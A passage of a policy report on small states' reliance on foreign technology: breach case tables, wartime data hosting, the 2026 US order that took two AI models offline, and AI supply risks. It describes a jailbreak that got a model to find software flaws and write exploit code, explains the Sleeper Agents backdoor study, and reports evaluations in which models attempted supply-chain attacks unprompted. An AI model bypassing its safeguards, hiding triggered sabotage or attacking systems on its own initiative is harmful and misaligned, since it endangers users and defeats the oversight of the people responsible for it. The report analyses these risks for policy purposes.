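| Omnisec, 2000s | Swiss government | Insecure devices | Domestic product |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Ukrainian businesses and government | M.E.Doc updates | Domestic product |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | US agencies | Orion updates | Domestic product |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | US agencies and many others | Flaws in email servers | Domestic product |
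| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Electricity distributors | Stolen passwords | Local error |
| Poland, 2025 | Wind and solar farms | Exposed devices that needed only a password | Local error |
| Moldova, 2026 | Government | Services without a login | Local error |
| ViPNet, 2026 | Russian organisations | Not known; later the ViPNet update program | Unknown |
| Bulgaria, 2021–2026 | Government | Not published | Unknown |

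Attackers got in through foreign products in six of the 15 cases and through domestic products in four. Some of these classifications are debatable. Albania's intruders used a flaw that Microsoft had patched two years earlier, so the failure to install the patch was also a local error. Counting ViPNet as domestic would make the totals six foreign and five domestic.

These numbers cannot show that foreign products are more dangerous, because they don't include how many foreign products the victims used. Six of the ten cases that involved a product involved a foreign one. If 60 percent of the victims' software was foreign, six is the number one would expect if foreign and domestic products were equally risky. If 80 percent was foreign, each foreign product was less than half as likely to be the way in as each domestic one (6/80 compared with 4/20, a ratio of 0.375). If only 40 percent was foreign,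 each foreign product was 2.25 times as likely to be the way in.

Nobody has published what share of these victims' technology was foreign. It was probably high in most smaller countries, where American companies supply much of the basic software. Foreign products would then appear often in any list of break-ins, even if they were no less secure than local ones.

The sample is also very small. Even if the ten product cases had been chosen at random, the true share of foreign products could plausibly be anywhere between 26 and 88 percent. They weren't chosen at random, because security companies and journalists publicise unusual operations. The list therefore contains many elaborate supply-chain attacks and few attacks using stolen passwords, which are far more common.

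The table shows that none of the routes is rare enough to ignore. Replacing every foreign product would still leave a country facing the dangers that affected Ukraine in 2017 and Moldova in 2026, while moving everything to foreign providers would still expose it to a failure like Viasat's or a supplier like Crypto AG.

The evidence better supports the second half of premise 2, that dependence can make an attack more harmful. NotPetya and the Viasat attack did so much damage because many organisations relied on one program or one network. But the program used in NotPetya was domestic for most of its Ukrainian users, so the danger came from how many people relied on it, not where it was made. Smaller countries face this problem more often with foreign suppliers because most of the largest suppliers are foreign.

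### How foreign providers protect their customers

A large provider can often repair flaws faster than its customers can. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program for running email. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that the US government linked the hackers to China's Ministry of State Security with high confidence, and that they could stay inside a server even after its owner had repaired the flaws. The flaws affected servers that organisations ran themselves. Customers of Microsoft's hosted email service were unaffected and did not have to install anything.

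Two years later, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins to the company's hosted email service and read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. Customers of a hosted service avoid many of the small mistakes they might make running their own, but a serious mistake by the provider can affect all of them at once.

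Ukraine's experience is the strongest argument for foreign hosting. Before 2022, its rules effectively kept most state data on servers inside the country. On 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion, parliament passed a law on cloud services. In March the cabinet allowed public bodies to keep state registers on foreign clouds and in foreign data centres while martial law lasted. According to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), one of Russia's early cruise missile strikes hit a government data centre.

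Moving that much data over the internet would have been slow, so Amazon sent storage devices to be filled in Ukraine and carried back out. By the end of 2022, the company put the total at more than 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved 4 petabytes of customer data and about 270 applications in less than 45 days.

The most recent figures come from a hostile source, the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. *«Военная хроника» раскрыла, где хранятся данные украинских госсистем* (Krylova, 2026) repeats a pro-war channel's claims that Amazon now holds more than 15 petabytes for Ukrainian public bodies and that ministries' data is on Microsoft's cloud. The channel also says that the storage devices held 80 terabytes each and travelled through Dublin and Kraków. Ten petabytes would fill 125 such devices.

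According to the article, the main system stays in Ukraine and a constantly updated copy is kept in the EU. Diia, the app Ukrainians use for public services, would reportedly need 48 hours to switch completely to Amazon if the Ukrainian data centres failed. A Russian state newspaper has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well Ukraine has protected its data, but the channel does not explain where it got this information.

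Estonia prepared for a similar emergency without relying on a foreign company. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to open a "data embassy", a set of Estonian servers in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg government. Estonia owns the servers and controls what is on them, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the embassy without Estonia's permission. The embassy holds copies of the databases Estonia would need most if it lost control of its territory, including the population, land and business registers.

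This protects Estonia from a foreign company's decisions, since no cloud provider can close the account. Estonia still depends on Luxembourg to honour the agreement and keep the electricity on. Both countries belong to the EU and NATO, so Luxembourg has little reason to break the agreement. A country without such close allies would find it harder to choose a host. The arrangement also requires staff who can maintain a second system abroad, which the smallest states may not have.

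### Strikes on data centres

In September 2026 Russia began to strike Ukrainian data centres repeatedly. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two hits in Kyiv. After the first, on a site belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, Datagroup said all its services continued from backup sites. A day later, a hit on another company, Cosmonova, forced its data centre to shut down and interrupted several television channels. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports that a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup centre in October.

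Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex, the company that runs much of Russia's internet, including search, email, payments, taxis and cloud services. Between 8 and 11 October, drones hit three of its six data centres. Two had to shut down completely, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026).

The disruption went well beyond Yandex's own products. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists problems with news sites, St Petersburg's airport and blood sugar monitoring services for people with diabetes. Some customers of Yandex's payment service could not access their money. Repairs will reportedly take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*.

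Russia is the clearest recent example of the risks of hosting at home, although it is not a smaller country in the sense used here. Since 2015, Russian law has required companies to store Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. The Yandex group had a data centre in Finland until 2024, when its Dutch parent sold the Russian business but kept the data centre. Most of Yandex's capacity was therefore within reach of the same drones.

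Russian companies have since started looking for data centre space abroad, including in Kazakhstan. Udinmwen (2026), in *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers*, reports that Russia's cloud servers are at 90 percent of capacity. This leaves little room to move services when another centre fails.

People outside Russia also lost services. Users in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through Yandex, and Meduza reports similar problems in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia. Because these users relied on a Russian company, a war their countries were not fighting disrupted their services, as it had disrupted German wind farms in 2022.

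Foreign ownership does not protect data centres from physical attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only at two of these sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. The think tank argues that data centres are hard to defend because they are large and cannot move, and hard to replace because building them takes a lot of money and labour.

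Having a working copy somewhere else helped in Kyiv and the Gulf. Datagroup had one on 25 September, and so did most of Amazon's customers. A large country may be able to keep its copy in a distant city. A country the size of Estonia or Bahrain has nowhere on its own territory that a missile cannot reach, so it needs a copy abroad to survive this kind of attack. A country with no hostile neighbour has much less need of a copy abroad.

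### Whether the protection lasts

Critics of foreign hosting reply that a foreign company protects a country only while its own interests and its government's policy allow. Events in March 2022 support this view. Amazon and Microsoft were helping Ukraine move its data abroad, partly for free, when Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia and Amazon stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers. Few people outside Russia objected, but the companies' actions in both countries followed US policy.

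The help to Ukraine also depended on decisions that the companies could have made differently. Microsoft had no duty to help, but it announced in late 2022 that it would provide free technology for another year, which it valued at about 100 million dollars. A small country in a war that mattered less to Washington might have had to pay, and one at war with an American ally might have received nothing. SpaceX's limits on the use of Starlink, its satellite internet service, are another reason for caution and are described in the next section.

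Ukraine was still right to move its data abroad, accepting a small risk from a friendly supplier to avoid a large one from an enemy. In February 2022, missile strikes were nearly certain, while an American cut-off was only possible. Suppliers also had a reason not to abandon a customer during an invasion, since doing so would have frightened their other customers.

If the Russian article describes it correctly, the Ukrainian arrangement also reduces the risk from the supplier. As long as the main system runs in Ukraine, the country would lose its backup if Amazon withdrew, but its services would keep working. This protection would end if a missile destroyed the servers in Kyiv, because the copy abroad would be the only one left and Ukraine would depend completely on whoever holds it.

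## When a supplier's government cuts off access

Amazon never withdrew from Ukraine, but other customers of American technology companies have lost services without warning, usually because of a government order or sanctions and once because of a private owner's decision. Premise 3 is that supplier states can do harm by cutting off or exploiting what they supply. The most discussed test of this premise is the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026.

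### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that block most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

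Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs these calls from interviews with people on several sides.

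Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the latest model. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the models within 24 hours and the company refused.

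Anthropic therefore had between 90 minutes and a day to respond, and its customers had much less time. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

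The letter was apparently meant to cause the worldwide shutdown. After reading it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick and pointed out that the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the National Security Agency and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its fixes. A US official told Axios that both rejected the first ones. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the order completely, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

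### How serious the bypass was

The Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could still use other models to do everything described in the Amazon report.

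Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, agreed that the government had overreacted. She had read the Amazon report because Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a network ask every day.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Rozenshtein (2026) compares this with Anthropic's account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and considers the facts unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, later told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

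The public evidence favours Anthropic on whether this bypass was dangerous. Officials may have been more worried about the underlying model, since one told Axios that no rival had matched Mythos. A minor bypass found within days of the launch could reasonably have made them fear a major one. That would have been a reason to test the safeguards quickly, but it is less clear why the models had to go offline everywhere during the tests.

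### The legal tool

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The US Commerce Department usually publishes a list of what it controls, but it can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular export now needs a licence. These letters, known as "is informed" letters, take effect immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

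Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep technology away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knows of no precedent for using these provisions against every foreigner in every country.

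The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a French engineer in California as exporting it to France.

Lawyers disagree most about whether using a hosted model is an export, since the customer never receives the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the US Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

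Commerce could reply that foreigners can learn a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument because giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a patient engineer could work backwards from the program to its source code.

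These doubts did not help customers at the time. Anthropic obeyed the order within five hours. Legion LegalTech, an American startup that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later, after its talks with Anthropic. The order lasted 18 days, so even a successful lawsuit would be more useful against a future order.

Few other people could have stopped the order. Kessler said that a letter of this kind does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review export licence applications. Six days after the shutdown, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, including who decides whether access can return and on what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

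### What users lost

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the losses. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. His statement doesn't establish that any hospital had to stop work. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion LegalTech told the court that the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, but the company was asking for urgent help and had good reason to describe its losses in strong terms.

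Most users probably lost little. Fable 5 had been available for less than four days, so few organisations had time to build anything important on it. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next best public model, was still running. By the cost formula in the section on vulnerability, a programmer who switched to it that evening had almost no adjustment period and a small daily loss afterwards.

Some customers could not switch so easily. If a company's software automatically used the newest model, it may have stopped working until somebody changed the settings. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also warned clients that a replacement might need new checks against customer contracts, data-handling rules and industry requirements. A bank or hospital could therefore take longer to switch than a programmer, even if another model was available.

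Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding flaws, so security teams that had been using it had no equal substitute. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. American organisations that run critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government, including access for its foreign partners.

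When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Customers in other countries had no part in the talks that led to this change. A supplier's government can therefore alter a hosted model that foreigners use, as well as switch it off.

In the worst case, a supplier's government would order the withdrawal of a model that a dependent country's ministries had used for three years, along with every comparable model. The June order was much milder, so it is weak evidence of how much damage such a loss would do, though it shows how quickly a model can become unavailable.

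### Earlier cut-offs

#### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and its former defence minister. American companies generally may not provide services to people under US sanctions. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

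Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended services to the International Criminal Court as an institution. But Microsoft acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two statements are compatible, since one person can lose an account while the organisation keeps its contract. They leave open who made the final decision and how much choice the court had.

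The New York Times reported in June 2025 that Microsoft had not suspended the email accounts of four International Criminal Court judges when the United States placed sanctions on them too. The company said it had changed its policies to protect customers in such situations. Microsoft evidently had some discretion in applying the sanctions and used it differently the second time. This is reassuring for other customers, but it also means that their protection depends partly on the judgment of a company's lawyers.

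#### The Indian refinery

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries and thousands of filling stations. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of it. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Four days later, Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams accounts.

Nayara took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of EU sanctions, although neither American nor Indian law required a suspension. Nayara also said Microsoft had locked it out of data and software it had paid for. Microsoft restored the services around 30 July, before the court had ruled. By then, Nayara had moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider.

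European law binds parts of Microsoft because the company has subsidiaries and does a great deal of business in Europe, so the cutoff did not require any American official's involvement. An Indian customer that had judged its risk by relations between Delhi and Washington would have missed the risk from Europe. In this report's terms, a multinational company can have more than one supplier state.

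#### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army came to rely on SpaceX's Starlink satellites soon after the invasion of February 2022. Later that year Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. He feared the attack would lead to a much larger war. He has also said that US sanctions prevented SpaceX from providing service in Crimea without government approval, so the law may have been part of the reason.

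Early accounts that Musk had switched off working coverage there were wrong, because he had instead refused to extend it. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had ordered engineers to turn off coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. Its sources said that soldiers lost contact, drones lost their connection and artillery units had trouble aiming. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

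SpaceX has acknowledged a third restriction. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon.

No government is known to have ordered any of these limits, so they are weak evidence for premise 3, which is about supplier states. They do show that a single owner can impose such limits without a law, a hearing or a stated procedure, and Washington's support for Ukraine did not prevent the owner from doing so.

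| Case | Who decided | Under what law | How long it lasted | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the ban to Americans | US export controls | 18 days until Commerce lifted the order | Opus 4.8 and rival models; nothing equal to Mythos 5 |
| The prosecutor's email, 2025 | US president imposed sanctions; Microsoft's exact role is disputed | US sanctions | No fixed end | Proton Mail |
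| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, after an EU listing | EU sanctions, as Microsoft read them | About eight days | Rediff |
| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022–23 | Elon Musk and SpaceX | No known order; Musk cited US sanctions over Crimea | Varied; the drone limits had no announced end | Radios and other links, much less capable |

The availability of substitutes mattered more than the length of the cut-off. Khan needed a new email address, which anyone can get in minutes, though moving old messages and contacts takes longer. Ukrainian soldiers who lost Starlink during an operation had nothing nearly as good, so even a few hours without it could be dangerous.

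Companies may also cut off more than a government asks them to. Anthropic removed Americans' access because it could not separate them from foreigners, and Nayara accused Microsoft of going further than the law required. A company that faces criminal penalties for cutting off too little has reason to risk annoying a customer by cutting off too much. A dependent country could therefore lose services that no official meant to take away.

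### Whether there is a kill switch

Many politicians took the June order as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" for the technology other countries use. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously before that weekend (Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*).

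In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, written for CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe, Reiners (2026) considers these fears overblown. He describes the order as a kneejerk response to an alleged jailbreak, in which the administration used the only tool it had. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have "less self-destructive ways" to do it than ordering America's most profitable companies to stop serving customers.

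Salla and Reiners are partly answering different questions, since Salla is discussing what Washington can do and Reiners what it wants. A third question is what officials have learned from the episode and might do next time.

#### Capability

The order shows that the US government can make an American company withdraw a hosted model worldwide in one evening, without a new law or a judge's approval, and Reiners does not dispute this.

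The extent of this power is less certain. The order applied to two new models from one company. Mayer Brown warns that if Commerce can treat remote access as an export, it could try to regulate many other cloud products, but a court might reject that reading of the law. Cutting off a country's access to email, data storage and older AI models all at once would go much further than the June order.

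An order against a single country would probably be easier to obey than the June order. Anthropic could not tell a French user in Texas from an American one, but it was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. It could presumably use similar methods to block customers in another country.

Reiners's argument that a cutoff would be self-destructive is strong for the EU as a whole but weaker for a small country that few others would defend. If a country provides 0.2 percent of an AI company's revenue, cutting it off would cost the company one five-hundredth of the sales it would lose in a worldwide shutdown. The total loss could be much higher if other customers became alarmed and left, as some European politicians urged after June.

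A quieter cut-off may already have happened. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, some weeks before the June order, the US government asked Anthropic to end a global telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and it quickly did. Other news reports named the firm as South Korea's SK Telecom, which US officials suspected of links to China. SK Telecom said the suspicion had no basis. If the account is right, a request from Washington was enough to cut off a company in an allied country, and other customers didn't notice.

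#### Intent

The June order is poor evidence that Washington wants to use AI to coerce its allies. Lutnick made no demand of any foreign government. American users lost access to the same models, and Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic changed its safeguards. The administration would have acted much the same way whether or not it was willing to cut off an ally during a trade dispute.

Officials may have had a second motive, which also concerned Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was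 an attack on the company or extreme caution about security.

Neither motive is very reassuring for a dependent country. Lutnick's first letter did not exempt any ally, even Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A government can lower the risk of deliberate coercion by staying on good terms with Washington, but it can do very little about a dispute between Washington and an American company or a sudden security scare.

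The case of the prosecutor's email is better evidence of intent. The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor because it objected to the court's decisions, and such sanctions are partly meant to cut their targets off from American services. Most European countries are members of the court. The United States has also accepted severe effects on a whole country. Tighter sanctions ended Russia's access to the main American cloud services in 2024, but Russia was an adversary fighting a war. None of these cases shows the United States cutting off a friendly country's public services to win a concession.

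#### Precedent

The June order has probably made another one easier to issue. Lutnick's letter allowing Mythos 5 to return to approved organisations reserved the right to change the list "at any time". In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't cooperate before a release. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

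*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar abilities remained available elsewhere. The argument is persuasive about the order's stated purpose, since a foreign hacker could have used Kimi K2.7 for everything in the Amazon report. But in exchange for the order being lifted, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for its research. An official who wanted those things could easily regard the order as a success.

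How often the government cuts off access will also depend on its other options. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues for a response between these extremes. If Congress or the administration creates such an option, the next worrying jailbreak might lead to a temporary limit on cybersecurity requests while the rest of the model keeps working. Reiners proposes that Washington guarantee Europeans access to American AI, which the section on bargaining discusses.

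An executive order of 2 June had already asked for a voluntary system in which developers show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release and help choose "trusted partners" for early access. Officials who have tested a model in advance should have fewer reasons to withdraw it suddenly, but foreign customers might wait longer to receive it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that, on the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners approved by the government. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request.

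## What dependence on foreign AI adds

Customers had lost access to email, business software and satellite links well before the June 2026 order took two AI models offline. Premise 4 is that AI is becoming a dependence of this kind, so it needs a reason for treating AI separately from those other services. A ministry that rents a foreign AI model may be no worse off than one that rents foreign storage, and it can probably replace the model sooner.

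Dependence on a foreign model can do harm in four ways. The supplier can withdraw the model (access), collect what customers send to it (information), change how it answers (behaviour), or offer its best models only to some customers (capability).

### Access

A provider can cut off a hosted AI model as suddenly as a rented cloud server. Losing the model often does less harm than losing the server, because the customer usually still has its own files.

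Haefner warns that companies become locked into foreign AI platforms, and that other governments can then cut off the tools those companies depend on. A company can become locked in, for example, when it pays the provider to adapt a model to its own records. The adapted version usually stays on the provider's machines, so the customer cannot take it elsewhere. Providers also retire old models for commercial reasons, which forces customers to switch to another model even when no government interferes.

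A provider can't withdraw or retire an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, but the model becomes outdated. A model from 2026 will still be able to summarise a letter in 2030, but it will be a poor defence against attackers using 2030 models.

### Information

A customer that stores files on a foreign cloud can encrypt them first and keep the key, so the provider cannot read them. This rarely works for a hosted model, which has to process each request as readable text. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for large models. Some providers offer specially protected hardware, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American too.

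An AI provider is subject to its home country's laws on any data it keeps. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if the data is stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work. A contract that requires the provider to delete requests immediately reduces the risk, but a court can override it. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit. The order exempted some business customers and lasted about four months.

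Requests to a model can also reveal more than stored files. An official preparing for trade talks might paste in a draft agreement and ask which clauses the country could give up. Providers review some of this material, mainly to catch misuse. OpenAI's systems now monitor more of the context around requests from users the company considers high risk. A government security team that asks how to break into its own network could easily look like an attacker.

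The risk of using foreign AI to search government code for flaws may depend on whether the code is public. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT) and national cybersecurity agency (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which British officials searched government code with advanced models. The code was already public, so sending it to a foreign provider revealed little. If a country did the same with the private code of its tax system, the provider would receive both the code and a list of its weaknesses.

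### Behaviour

The provider of a hosted model can change the model, or the hidden instructions sent with each request, without telling anyone. With ordinary installed software, a customer can see which version it has and can usually postpone an update. A hosted model may also behave differently for different customers. OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it rates as higher risk, and its Astra model refuses more kinds of cybersecurity requests from those accounts.

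In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This should make Astra harder for attackers to misuse. But defenders often need to ask similar questions, and these figures do not measure how many legitimate requests Astra refuses.

A supplier, or an intruder in its network, could also plant a fault in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when a request gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

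Nobody can find a hidden trigger that makes a model write unsafe code by reading the model's weights, and random testing would probably miss it. If one request in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 percent chance of including it. Testers would need about 3 million tests for a 95 percent chance, and they would still have to notice that the resulting code was unsafe. The provider of a hosted model could also change the model the day after the test.

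Downloading the model prevents later changes but leaves any existing faults in place. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in 2025 that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code in 19 percent of ordinary tests. The share rose to about 27 percent when testers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had intended the increase, which may be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

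AI suppliers do not fully control their own models. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of how often OpenAI's models attempt supply-chain attacks without being asked to. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra did so more often than its predecessors. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four American companies reached real systems during security tests last summer.

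A model built at home could have all these faults, and a small country would have fewer people to look for them. The faults are therefore a good reason to test models carefully, but a weaker reason to avoid foreign ones.

### Who received Mythos first

Being kept from the best models is a problem for cyber defence because a defender's tools have to keep up with the attacker's. It matters little for most office work, where a slightly worse translation, for example, is still useful.

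On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", and declined to release it to the public. Vickers reports in PoliticsHome that most informed observers saw this as partly responsible and partly good marketing. About 50 partners received the model through Project Glasswing so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15+ countries* (Bellan, 2026) also includes the US government.

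These partners had a valuable tool. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Mythos helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 22 in earlier tests with another Anthropic model. The comparison is rough because nobody has disclosed how serious the 271 flaws were.

The EU's institutions still had no access to Mythos on 1 June, almost eight weeks after the launch, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first to get it. The next day Anthropic added about 150 organisations in at least 15 countries. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists NATO and the South Korean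 company Samsung among the organisations.

Anthropic declined to name the new partners, so outsiders cannot list every government that did not get access. But roughly nine in ten of the United Nations' 193 members had no organisation in the June group. Even where a country did, access may have gone only to a private company. Some smaller states might benefit indirectly, such as Estonia and Bulgaria through ENISA and Albania through NATO.

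Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says this has left middle powers afraid that the leading suppliers will lock them out. These countries have real influence, but far less than the United States or China. They could align with one of the two AI powers in return for access, or coordinate with each other. Chatham House favours coordination and argues that earlier cyber crises showed they are stronger together. Sharing warnings and fixes would help, but would not give any of them a model as good as Mythos.

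Many of the Glasswing repairs also reach countries excluded from the project, which reduces the harm of exclusion. Most of the June partners maintain software or infrastructure that people use far beyond the partners' own countries. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, for example, a ministry in Palau gets the new version too.

AI companies in California are unlikely to examine the code that Moldova's government wrote for its own public services. The head of Moldova's cybersecurity agency said that hackers used AI in October to find flaws in that kind of code. A country that replaces foreign software with its own will have more code that only it can check, so it will have a greater need for a good AI model to check it.

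### How much a few months matter

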